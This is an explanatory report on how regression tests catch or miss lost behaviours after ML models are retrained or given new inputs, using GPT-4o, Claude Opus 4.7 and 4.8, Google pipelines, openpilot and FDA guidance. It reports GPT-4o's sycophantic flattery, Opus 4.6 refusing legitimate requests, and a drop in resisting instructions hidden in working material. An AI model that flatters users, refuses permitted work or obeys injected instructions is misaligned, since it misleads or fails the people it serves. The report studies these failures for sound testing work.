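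OpenAI's stored tests generally gave good results, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the trial partly measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new training signal also used. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems.

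Some of the expert testers who tried the model before release thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust its good metrics over these vague doubts and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was much faster than Anthropic's response to the faults of August 2025, probably because every user had received the same flawed model and flattery is easy to recognise in a screenshot.

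OpenAI has since said that it will treat issues such as deception, poor reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if trials with users go well. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an early trial for volunteers.

This is a well-documented hidden regression after a retraining, since the earlier version gave more balanced answers. OpenAI doesn't report a new tokenizer or prompt format. Better use of memory might count as a change to the model's inputs, but OpenAI gives too little detail to tell. It also says it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

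### What changed with Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, was a retrained model with two changes to its inputs, a different tokenizer and larger images. No single incident followed, but the results of many tests from before and after the release are public. The system card, a report that Anthropic publishes with each major model, is 232 pages long. The newsletter writer thezvi reviews the safety results in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* and covers the model's abilities and users' reactions in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*.

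| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless requests refused | 0.71% | 0.28% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Structural biology | 31% | 74% |
| Finding passages in a very long conversation (MRCR, 256,000 tokens) | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| Recognising a shared theme (tested by Lech Mazur) | 80.6 | 72.8 |

The larger images probably caused one of the gains. Scores on a test of reading scientific figures rose from 59.3% to 78.6% in one setting and from 76.7% to 86.4% in another, and Anthropic attributes the increase to the higher resolution.

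The largest loss is nearly 33 points, on the long-conversation test. Thezvi understands that Opus 4.6 had scored so well by using a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't allow. The tokenizer could also matter. If the test's length was set with a different tokenizer, a text of 256,000 tokens might become as many as 346,000 for Opus 4.7, which would make the task harder. Separating the two explanations would require giving both versions the same thinking budget and the same text.

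Safety results were also mixed. In about 700 exchanges on ambiguous subjects, Opus 4.7 more often accepted the user's stated reason for asking and gave specific answers straight away, while Opus 4.6 more often began with scepticism and warnings. Anthropic's policy experts judged the change an improvement where Opus 4.6 had refused legitimate requests outright, such as educational questions about hate and discrimination, but they noted that people with bad intentions could exploit it.

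The same tendency caused problems in conversations about eating disorders. Opus 4.7 gave a user a detailed list of the foods with the most protein per calorie, several turns after the user had described unhealthy calorie restriction. Anthropic considers this advice too precise for that user. Thezvi disagrees because the list is easy to find on the web and useful to many people. Whether a documented change counts as a decline in a safeguard can therefore depend on whose standard is applied.

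Two smaller declines would be easy to miss in an overall score. In a test of social bias, Opus 4.7 was slightly less accurate on questions whose text gave enough information to answer them. Anthropic thinks the model overcorrected to avoid stereotypes. In a few cases, the model also repeated official positions of the Chinese government when the questions were in Chinese or the system prompt described a business with links to China. Anthropic calls this a regression and found nothing similar for other countries.

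None of the explanations that Anthropic or thezvi gives for these declines involves the tokenizer, though neither describes a test of the tokenizer alone.

Other product changes further complicated outside testing. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic changed the system prompt of its Claude.ai website along with the model. Claude Code got its instruction to write less on the same day. The release also added safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and some versions of the product temporarily inserted a malware warning into conversations where it didn't belong.

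Mazur, whose results thezvi quotes, found that Opus 4.7 refused more than half of a set of word-grouping puzzles and 13% of requests for short stories. On the puzzles it answered, it scored 90.9%, compared with 94.7% for Opus 4.6. The model itself might have become more likely to refuse such tasks, or a new filter might have blocked them, and the scores alone don't show which happened. He also found the new version clearly better at persuasion and at a bargaining game.

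Customers also had to look for regressions in their own uses of Opus 4.7, which follows instructions more literally than earlier models. Those models sometimes ignored parts of a prompt, so Anthropic advised users to adjust their prompts. For example, a shop's prompt might say that every answer must end with a link to the returns page. If the old model left the link out of condolences to a bereaved customer, the shop would not have known that the instruction was badly written. The new model would include the link, making that reply worse even though the model would score higher on a test of following instructions.

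Scores can also fall back at the next release. Claude Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports improvements over Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment, with far fewer reckless actions and unnecessary refusals. But the new model was somewhat less able to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on, an area where Opus 4.7 had improved on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. The card's summary mentions no new tokenizer, so this looks like an ordinary regression after retraining, and Anthropic found it before release.

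### Outages in one Google pipeline

Incident reports describe single cases, so estimating how common each type of fault is requires a longer record. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) studied one of Google's largest and oldest systems for continuously training models. They found that most of its outages had little to do with machine learning. More often, they came from problems with running a system across many computers.

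Papasian and Underwood's published abstract gives no numbers, but a colleague's slides, *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), report that 30% of the outages over 15 years were inherent to machine learning and 40% were inherent to distributed systems. The two shares might overlap, because Papasian and Underwood sorted each outage both by whether it involved machine learning and by whether it involved distributed computing. Neither source gives the number of outages, so readers can't judge how precise the percentages are.

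Common causes included releases that engineers hadn't checked properly, overloaded servers, and unexpected interactions between systems. Anthropic's routing fault, which a change to load balancing made far worse, would fit this list.

The Google figures are a poor guide to how often retraining removes a rare behaviour. They include only events that someone noticed and reported, and engineers notice a stopped pipeline much sooner than a model that no longer handles some unusual case. The 30% figure might therefore understate the share of faults that come from the models themselves. The data also come from a single company and end before the spread of large language models.

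Underwood (2021) argues in *ML Outage Fable* that the public is often first to detect an incident because model quality is hard to monitor, which is a reason to expect such a gap. The talk describes a serious outage, but Underwood (2021) explains in *Nothing to Recommend It* that he anonymised and recast the real events. The story can therefore illustrate how an investigation goes, but its details aren't evidence of what happened at any company.

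McGlohon recommends checking changes to data as carefully as changes to code. She suggests that engineers try new programs and settings in a separate test environment, score each new version of the model on labelled data, and look for anomalies in the features, the individual values a model takes as input. A team that only tested new programs and settings could miss a change in the inputs from a data supplier.

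### Features computed in two places

Many companies compute a model's features twice, once in bulk for training and once in the live service, often with separate code. If the two programs compute a feature differently, the live model receives inputs that mean something different from those it was trained on. Engineers call this training-serving skew.

Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance that a customer will fail to repay from income alone, measured in thousands of dollars:

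chance of default = 1 / (1 + exp(0.05 × income))

Some customers don't state their income. The training code replaces the missing value with the average, 40, and the model gives these customers a risk of 12%. A programmer who writes the live version of that code uses 0 instead, and the same customers get a risk of 50%. The weights are correct, and the model would pass any test on stored data, because the training code produced that data.

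Retraining can create this fault, for example when a team improves how it fills in missing values and retrains the model on the result, but forgets to update the live service. The new model then runs with old code that matched only the old model. Rare cases are especially exposed, because two programs are likely to differ in how they handle missing or unusual values.

In a blog post on failed models, the data company Hex cites a warning by the engineer Chip Huyen that much of what looks like a change in the outside world is really an internal error, such as a pipeline bug, missing values filled in incorrectly, or features that a team extracts differently in training and in service. Hex advises looking for such errors before retraining. This is sensible because retraining on faulty inputs may build the fault into the new version. But the claim that internal errors cause a "large percentage"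 of apparent changes is an experienced engineer's impression, not a measurement.

### What engineers say about their own releases

Interviews can uncover incidents that companies never publish. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for deployed models, for 45 to 75 minutes each. Six worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at medium-sized companies and six at companies with 1,000 or more. Their products ranged from self-driving cars to banking and advertising.

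The researchers found participants through their professional networks and open calls on Twitter and in online groups for machine-learning engineers. People who join such groups and volunteer for an interview probably care more than average about good practice. The researchers say the low share of women, 22%, may be a sign of a biased sample. Participants described their own work, and nobody checked their accounts against company records.

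Newer studies add little about replacing deployed models. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) also draws on interviews with 18 engineers, apparently the same ones. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) has a new sample of 13 practitioners in Europe, with a median of four years' experience, but it examines how teams first turn a prototype into a product.

Adding new inputs to a model and retraining it seems to be routine outside the well-known cases. Nine of the 18 engineers recommended improving a model by giving it more information, typically new features, and one said that most machine-learning projects at their organisation were of this kind. Each of these projects changes the input pipeline and replaces the model. If the sample is at all typical, the shortage of public cases reflects what companies publish more than how often such updates happen.

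Teams retrained their models frequently, at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months. None of the participants described a scientific way of choosing the interval. At one company, training took three to four hours, so engineers started the next run when the last one finished. A team on that schedule replaces its model six or more times a day and can't have people try each version by hand. Manual testing was the only check that gave a hint of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

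Ten of the engineers described adding failures from the live product to their test data. At a small company that worked on language, three people met weekly to review every failed prediction, and analysts then collected similar examples to test future versions. A manager at a large self-driving company said the team no longer relied on average scores alone and also tested selected situations, such as roundabouts, pedestrians and cyclists. These tests are limited because many of the groups on which a model does badly are discovered only after release.

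Ten engineers also described releasing a model in stages. One manager in advertising said all the stages together could take several months. Several engineers used shadow mode, which runs the new model on live data without showing users its output. This can't fully test a product that learns from users' reactions, such as a video recommender, because users can't react to recommendations they don't see.

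These counts show that a practice exists, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the interviews were open-ended. An engineer who didn't mention staged releases might still have used them.

Some of the most useful evidence concerns mistakes in the tests. Seven participants recalled bugs that arose because colleagues defined a successful test differently. At a retail company, each engineer working on one model had a private, slightly modified copy of the main evaluation program. A new version of the model could then pass one engineer's test and fail another's, and an apparent difference between two versions might come from differences between the tests. The company standardised the program in response. An engineer at a medium-sized self-driving company said that standard tests slowed its releases, but that the company preferred the delay to releasing a bad model.

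Monitoring after release was less satisfactory. Teams checked that values were within set limits, columns had the expected type, and not too many entries were missing. In the lender example, an income of 0 would pass all three checks, and filling every gap with 0 would make the data look more complete. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that the hard part was deciding how large a change should trigger an alert. Two others had used commercial monitoring services whose alerts didn't prevent failures.

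The manager at the self-driving company wanted to merge many small models into fewer large ones, to avoid the regressions that occur when one model depends on another's output. Merging them would remove some of the hidden connections that Sculley and colleagues warned about, but it would also remove intermediate results that engineers can inspect. Several participants valued outputs that a person could interpret when something went wrong.

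Six of the 18 engineers described responding to a faulty model by switching to a simpler, earlier or retrained version, and OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. Teams can't go back to an old model if it needs a sensor that the product no longer has.

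## How regression suites are built and what they miss

Before a team replaces a deployed model, it can run stored tests that take minutes, simulate whole drives if the model controls a vehicle, and then give the new version to a few users. These checks catch different regressions. A new sensor or tokenizer can make some of the checks unusable until the team rebuilds them.

### Kinds of test

A fixed case is a stored input and the behaviour the model must show. Most fixed cases come from past failures. If a self-driving car once drove past a stopped school bus at night, the team keeps the recording and requires every later version to stop. The test shows if that exact failure returns, but a new version could pass and still miss a bus stopped at a different angle.

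A slice test scores a group of related cases, such as 300 recordings of stopped school buses, and fails if the score drops by more than a set amount. It can reveal a general decline that a test on a single recording would miss, provided someone has thought to define the slice and labelled its cases.

In a behavioural test with controlled edits, the team changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. A model that refuses to help someone break into a house should still refuse if the request contains a typo, while adding "not" to a favourable film review should make the predicted rating less favourable. The team doesn't always need to know the right answer, because if a harmless typo changes the answer, something is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues popularised such tests for language models in 2020 with a method called CheckList. The tests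 cover only the details that somebody thought to change.

Log replay uses real recordings, including messy scenes that nobody would have invented. But the recording can't react to the new version. Suppose the new version would brake at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds where the old one kept its speed. It would end up

½ × 3 × 2² = 6 metres

behind the place from which the cameras recorded the next part of the scene, so from then on the recording doesn't show what the new version would have seen.

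A simulator calculates the view from the new position and how other road users respond. It can therefore test a whole manoeuvre, such as waiting until a school bus pulls in its stop arm, and events too dangerous to stage. It misses failures that depend on details the simulator gets wrong. This is a bigger concern if the team also trains the model in the simulator, because the model might learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and a test in the same simulator would not reveal this. The company comma trained the driving model in *openpilot 0.11*, a release of its open-source driver-assistance software, entirely in a simulator that is itself a neural network.

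Shadow mode runs the new version on live inputs, including situations missing from every archive. The new version's decisions have no effect, so shadow mode has the same limitation as log replay. The team also needs something to compare those decisions with, such as the decisions of the old version or a human driver. In *openpilot 0.9.9*, comma used shadow mode for a component that estimates how long a car takes to respond to steering commands, and planned to start using the estimates in the next release.

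A staged release tests what happens when people and other systems respond to the new version, but it exposes real users to that version's failures. It works best if the team decides beforehand which results will trigger a rollback and keeps the old version ready to run.

### Turning a field failure into a permanent test

Suppose a driverless taxi stops for a school bus but moves off while children are still crossing. Engineers save the raw sensor data, the software version, the map and the settings, since the failure may not reappear without them. They then reproduce it in replay or simulation.

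Next they define the correct behaviour. The taxi has to stay where it is until the bus's lights are off and its stop arm is in, so the test has to last that long.

The engineers run the test on several versions. It should fail on the faulty version and pass on the corrected one. If it passes on a version older than the faulty one, the failure was a regression.

A model can easily pass a single recording by luck, so the team adds variations with rain, darkness or a different type of bus. It labels them all as a slice and keeps some out of the training data. It also decides whether a failure blocks a release or only prompts a review, and who may change the expected answer if the law or the product changes.

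Saving the raw data also lets the team reprocess old images if the image-processing software changes later. Finished images would permanently keep the old processing.

### When a new sensor makes old tests unusable

| Test | After a new camera or lidar | After a new tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cases, slices and controlled edits | Need new or converted recordings | Still work if stored as text |
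| Log replay | Old logs lack the new sensor's data | Still works if the logs contain the text |
| Simulation | Needs a simulated version of the new sensor | Still works, though length limits may need changing |
| Shadow mode | Needs vehicles with the new sensor, and both sensors to compare versions | Still works |
| Staged release | Still works, but rollback may need the old sensor | Still works if rollback restores the old tokenizer too |

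The most reliable way to replace old recordings is to fit the car with both sets of sensors for a time. Each version then gets real data from the same scene, so the team can count negative flips directly. The comparison is still imperfect, because two cameras can't occupy the same place and the extra hardware may block part of the view. The car also follows the decisions of only one version.

A bigger problem is that test drives record few rare events. If a car meets a stopped school bus at night once every 10,000 kilometres, 20 test cars that each drive 50,000 kilometres will record about 100 such scenes. An archive built up over years by a whole fleet might have thousands. In medicine, photographing a skin lesion with two cameras is easy, but a second mammogram on a different machine gives the patient an extra dose of X-rays.

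Converting old recordings preserves the rare events but changes how they look. Some conversions only discard information. For example, a team can imitate a lidar with half as many beams by deleting every other beam, as long as the remaining beams point in roughly the right directions. Adding information means inventing measurements that the old sensor never made. If the conversion software fills in a clean, typical bus where the real one was half hidden by glare, the new model will pass too easily. If it blurs the bus, the model may fail a test that it would pass on the road. Recordings converted in a way that suits one model may also be a poor test for the next, since converted training data helped some of Embacher and colleagues' detectors far more than others.

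Restaging a scene produces real data from the new sensor. It suits events that are easy to arrange, such as a parked bus with flashing lights. But a closed track has little traffic, dummies may stand in for children, and the organisers will probably choose a clear view and decent weather, so the restaged scene may lack whatever made the original difficult. To find out whether a failure is a regression, the team also has to run the old version on the same staged scene, so it must keep at least one car with the old sensors.

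A sensible plan would combine these methods. The team could record a few hundred scenes with both sensors, convert the old sensor's recordings, and check whether the new model behaves the same way on them as on the new sensor's recordings. If the behavior usually matches for buses but not for cyclists, the team can use converted recordings for buses and stage or collect the cyclist scenes with the new sensor.

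### openpilot's public tests

openpilot runs on a device with cameras that owners mount on the windscreen. Because its test code is public, it offers an unusually detailed view of how a driving company handles old recordings.

*Process replay*, a page of the project's documentation, describes a test that plays a recorded stretch of driving through nine programs, including those for planning and calibration. The test uses one recording for each make of car and compares the programs' output with stored output from a version known to work. If the output changes, the developer checks whether the change was intentional and, if so, updates the stored output.

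This suits ordinary code because most edits should leave most outputs unchanged. Retraining a neural network changes almost every output, so a developer would have to replace the whole reference and could easily accept a harmful change along with the intended ones. The nine programs don't include the driving model. comma had a reference test for the software that runs its models, but the test rarely failed, showed nothing about driving behaviour and needed a manual update for every new model. The company replaced it with comparison plots for a developer to inspect and a simulated drive along a fixed route.

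One recording per make also leaves gaps. The openpilot 0.9.9 release included a fix for a regression involving the button that switches the system on in some older Hyundai cars. A recording from a newer Hyundai would not have shown it.

Old recordings become less useful when a system's cameras change. An earlier OpenPilot release introduced a driving model that takes video from two road-facing cameras, one of them wide-angle, but some old logs have no wide-angle video. Qodo's *Testing Process Replay Engagement Verification in OpenPilot* shows the code that rebuilds old logs, which includes wide-angle video only if the log has it and substitutes a dummy feed for the driver-facing camera. Developers can still use a log without wide-angle video to test planning and control, but not to test how well a model recognises objects with two cameras or notices a distracted driver.

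Another test in Qodo's collection sends the driving model blank frames sized for one particular image sensor. It can confirm that the program runs, but a model that can no longer recognize cars could also pass. Qodo also shows a test of the image-processing code that reduces each result to a short code called a hash. The hash changes if a single pixel does, so the test is very good at detecting a change but can't show whether the change matters. When comma moved image processing to a different chip, it reported that the new images were indistinguishable from the old ones, but a hash test would still have failed if any pixel differed.

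In two releases, comma changed a model's inputs and retrained it. For openpilot 0.9.9, it trained the driving model on 5 frames a second instead of 20 and reduced the live model's input to the same rate. The company was about to move to a new simulator that works at the lower rate, and it made this change in the old simulator first to check that the rest of the training process still worked. Making the changes separately makes a later fault easier to trace. The company also published test reports for the model, including one that compares its output with the path a human driver took around traffic cones.

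For *openpilot 0.10.3*, comma added recordings from its newest device, the comma four, to the training data for the driver-monitoring model because the driver-facing camera had moved. Neither release announcement reports a lost behaviour, so both are examples of retraining after an input change with no known regression.

### Text tests and loss per byte

Changing the tokenizer does much less damage to a suite. A test that stores a question and an acceptable answer as text works with any tokenizer, but tests that count or score tokens need more care.

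A length limit in a regression test can cut off answers after a tokenizer change. Claude Opus 4.7's tokenizer can turn the same text into 1.35 times as many tokens as its predecessor's, so an answer that used 800 tokens could need 1,080 and exceed a limit of 1,000. Raising the limit allows a fair comparison of the models' answers. But customers may have the same limit in their own software, so the team should also run the test with the original limit.

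Score thresholds can shift too. Suppose a test requires the model to give the word "dogs" a probability of at least 50% as the next token. If the new tokenizer splits the word into "dog" and "s", the test has to multiply the probability of "dog" by the probability that "s" follows. Safety monitors with fixed thresholds also need checking, as Shire and Kim's results showed.

Average loss per token isn't comparable between tokenizers, because they cut the same text into different numbers of pieces. Predicting a long piece is harder than predicting a short one, but the model has fewer pieces to predict. The solution is to add up the loss over the whole text and divide by its length in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

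loss per byte = total loss / bytes = (tokens / bytes) × loss per token

In a made-up example, both versions of a model read the same 1,000 bytes of text.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Total loss (nats) | 500 | 480 |
| Loss per byte (nats) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Loss per byte (bits) | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The new version's predictions are slightly better than the old one's, because it gives the complete text a higher probability, even though the 20% rise in loss per token looks like a serious regression. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, adopts bits per byte as the best compromise when tokenizers differ. The calculation ignores the probability the model gives to other tokenizations of the same text, but *Paloma* cites work that found this typically changes the result by less than 0.5%. *Lessons from the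 Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also describes measures per word, which avoid the problem of differing tokenizers too.

Loss per byte is fair in the sense that two models with identical predictions for every text get identical scores. It is not completely neutral, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. An untrained model that gives each of V tokens the same probability has a loss of ln V per token. If the old tokenizer in the example had 32,000 tokens and the new one 128,000, the untrained models would score

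old: 0.25 × ln 32,000 = 2.59 nats per byte

new: 0.20 × ln 128,000 = 2.35 nats per byte

Before either model is trained, a new model can score better than the old one because its tokenizer packs common strings into single tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared two real tokenizers with about 200,000 tokens each and found a gap of 0.88 bits per byte between untrained models. They also proved that no measure can avoid this advantage if it gives identical predictions the same score and gives the best score only to the true probabilities.

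Loss per byte is also a poor guide to whether a model kept its abilities. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that another researcher had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. If lower loss reliably meant better results, the correlation between loss and test scores would be close to −1. It was −0.30 for school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for grammar. In 49 models tested on multiple-choice questions, most of the difference in loss between tokenizers came from how strongly a model expected an answer in the right format, rather than from how well it chose between the options. A team can use loss per byte to check that a new tokenizer hasn't badly damaged text prediction, but it still has to test refusals, arithmetic and other behaviours directly.

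### Evidence from language-model services and code

Companies that rent a language model over the internet can't inspect its training, so they depend on their own regression tests. Ma, Yang and Kästner studied this situation in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), using five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. They used four different prompts to ask each model to identify toxic comments in two collections, and treated every pair of models as a possible update.

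Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons, and 10.9% of individual predictions across all 80 went from right to wrong. Even among the updates that raised accuracy, 87.9% made at least one correct prediction wrong. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so a suite made up only of borderline cases would miss most of them.

Whether an update improved accuracy also depended on the test data and the prompt. An update from one 2022 model to the next raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 points on general internet comments and lowered it by 16.8 points on discussions between programmers. In another update, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a one-line prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. A provider's own tests can't cover every customer's prompts, so customers have to include their own prompts in their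 suites. Some of the updates replaced a model that continued plain text with one that expected chat messages. This changed the prompt format as well as the weights, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

The researchers argue for testing slices of the data separately. In the programmers' discussions, 90% of the regressions were on toxic examples, which made up only 42.5% of the collection. Averages can mislead even more on the general comments, where only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A program that labelled every comment harmless would score 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study.

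Requiring every case to pass would also be impractical. If a suite has 100 independent cases and the model passes each one 99% of the time, it will pass them all in only 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰), even if nothing has changed. Ma and colleagues suggest thresholds for whole slices and statistical tests that allow for random variation. A few behaviours, such as refusing to give bomb-making instructions, may still justify requiring every case to pass.

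A regression suite for models that write code can run the code they produce. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared old and new models on two collections of Python tasks, using unit tests to check whether programs gave the right answers, automatic checks for untidy or faulty code, and measurements of speed and memory use.

Fine-tuning on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%, and merging a coding model with a general-purpose one reduced correctness by up to 18%. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at including the imports and declarations its code needed. Switching from GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4o mini worsened execution time by up to 80%. A suite that checked only for correct answers would have missed this slowdown. These are the largest losses found, not typical ones. *RobuNFR* (2025), which tests whether generated code meets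 requirements such as readability, also warns that an apparently unchanged model can do better or worse depending on the benchmark.

Abbassi and colleagues report that their suite judged differences more accurately than language models acting as reviewers. They tested this on one pair of models, chosen because they were hard to tell apart. Neither they nor Ma and colleagues could measure how many regressions their suites missed, because nobody had a complete list. Tesla and Waymo have described shadow mode, simulation and tests built from field failures, but their published accounts don't include a success rate.

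A team could estimate how well its regression suite detects faults by planting some. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and comma does it with openpilot's ordinary safety code. For a model, the team could remove most school buses from the training data, retrain, and check whether the suite detects the resulting regression. This is expensive with a large model, and it measures only how well the suite detects the kinds of fault the team chose to plant.

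### Fixing the tests before retraining

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI agree on tests in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If its original application includes a predetermined change control plan describing future changes, it can make those changes later without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

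In guidance from December 2024, the FDA expects the manufacturer to write a plan for how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The plan should set the acceptance criteria before any retraining, so that the manufacturer can't lower the standard after a disappointing result. It should also state that if a change fails its tests, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may test the change again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

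Developers need to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose a device detects 95% of cases and each update is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the version before it. After five updates, the device could detect only 90% of cases without failing a test. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original would stop the decline at 94%.

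The guidance includes hypothetical examples of models whose input devices change. In one, software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays works with specific X-ray machines. The manufacturer plans to retrain it and add new machines, and it must perform statistically as well on those as on the old ones. In another, a skin-lesion program designed for one camera can move to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. The plan did not include heat-sensing cameras, so the manufacturer would need to submit a new application to use one.

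A model could perform equally well on average on two machines and still do worse on one of them for a rare condition. The guidance addresses this with questions for the manufacturer, including which difficult cases and high-risk groups it will test, whether better sensitivity will reduce specificity too much (causing more false alarms), and whether it will be able to restore the previous version. The answers depend on the manufacturer and FDA's reviewers, and the guidance gives no evidence of how many regressions such plans prevent.

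The recommendations are not binding, but departing from an authorised plan can make a device illegal to sell. A plan covers only changes made by the AI's manufacturer, so it would not stop a hospital from upgrading its mammography machines, as happened in Grampian.

### Why a suite isn't enough

A regression suite mostly tests for failures that someone has already seen or imagined. A new sensor can introduce new kinds of failure, such as those caused by reflections that the old lens never produced, which the old product's tests won't cover. Passing a large suite can also make a team too confident, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

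Teams can also train towards the tests by adding test cases to the training data, and choosing between versions by their test scores has a similar effect. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that would each pass 90% of cases in the long run, and tests them on 400 cases. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92.8% on average, although it is no better than the others. FDA recommends keeping test data away from developers, and asks manufacturers that reuse it how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it. Replacing part of the suite regularly would help, but it would make scores harder to compare over time.

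Regression suites can be combined with exploratory testing, in which people or other AI models try to make the new version fail without following a script. These testers can notice an odd tone or an unexpected reflection that no stored test measures, though they tend to try whatever comes to mind easily.

Developers can also run the old and new versions on a large set of unlabelled inputs and examine the cases where they disagree. If the versions disagree on 2% of 100,000 recordings, reviewers only have to check 2,000, and they don't have to guess beforehand which slice will get worse. After a change of sensor, this requires recordings from both sensors or a reliable way to convert between them.

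Field monitoring can reveal faults in the tests themselves. The company comma once found that its driver-monitoring system's rate of distraction alerts in customers' cars differed by 60% from the rate its validation tests had predicted. The model had passed because the tests ran it on ordinary computers, while customers' devices ran it on a chip that introduced errors into the calculation.

Monitoring detects a failure only if the failure leaves a trace, and by then someone has been exposed to it. A staged release limits exposure but slows discovery. If 1% of a fleet gets the new version, those cars will take about 100 times as long as the full fleet would to encounter their first stopped school bus at night.

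## How many test cases it takes to notice a rare loss

A new version can pass every test and still have a fault too rare for that number of tests to show.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a version fails a certain kind of test with probability p. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

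(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that 300 clean scenarios rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean run if the version fails once in 1,000 tests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
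| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If one of the tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 tests.

The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to calculate this upper limit instead of assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients. It applies to slices of a test set too, so if only 12 of the 300 scenarios show a school bus, the upper limit for school buses is 22%.

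Waymo's crash figures show how much the number of trials matters. Through June 2026, its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million driverless miles in Los Angeles, so the upper bound on the rate of such crashes is 0.04 per million miles, well below the company's benchmark of 0.15 for human drivers. They also had none in Atlanta, but drove only 8.6 million miles there. The upper bound there is 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22, so the clean record doesn't yet show that the cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

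The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations the product will meet. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions about a model's behaviour and worded each one six ways. He treats the resulting 180 prompts as 30 independent tests, because a model that answers one wording well will probably answer the other five well too. If the model passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would therefore be about 10%, not 1.7%. Twenty simulated variations of one school-bus recording are not 20 independent tests either.

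Earlier knowledge can tighten the bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* for using all available information instead of a deliberately cautious limit. If a team has good reason to count 700 earlier clean tests alongside 300 new ones, the bound falls from 1% to 0.3%. After a camera change, though, it is hard to say how many of the old version's 700 tests still count.

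### Comparing versions on the same cases

Suppose the old version gets 95 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 89. If the two versions were tested on different sets of 100 cases, the six-point gap could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.12), since one set might have been harder. Testing both versions on the same set rules out a difference in difficulty and lets the team look directly at the cases where their results differ.

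The usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores every case that both versions got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number of broken cases and c the number of fixed ones. If the versions are equally good, each changed case is as likely to be broken as fixed, like a coin toss. With N = b + c, and b larger than c, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(N, b) + C(N, b + 1) + … + C(N, N)] / 2ᴺ

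where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from N. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this form to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama. If the update fixed nothing, the formula shrinks to 2 / 2ᵇ.

| Broken | Fixed | p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |

By the common standard of p < 0.05, it takes at least six broken cases to conclude that the new version is worse if none were fixed, and at least eight if one was fixed.

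Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided version of the test, which checks only for losses and halves these p-values. Five broken cases are then enough, provided the team chose the one-sided test before seeing the results. They also calculate that if a typical language model has 50% accuracy and an update changes the result on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing and treating the two scores as independent overstates the uncertainty of their difference by a factor of about 2.2.

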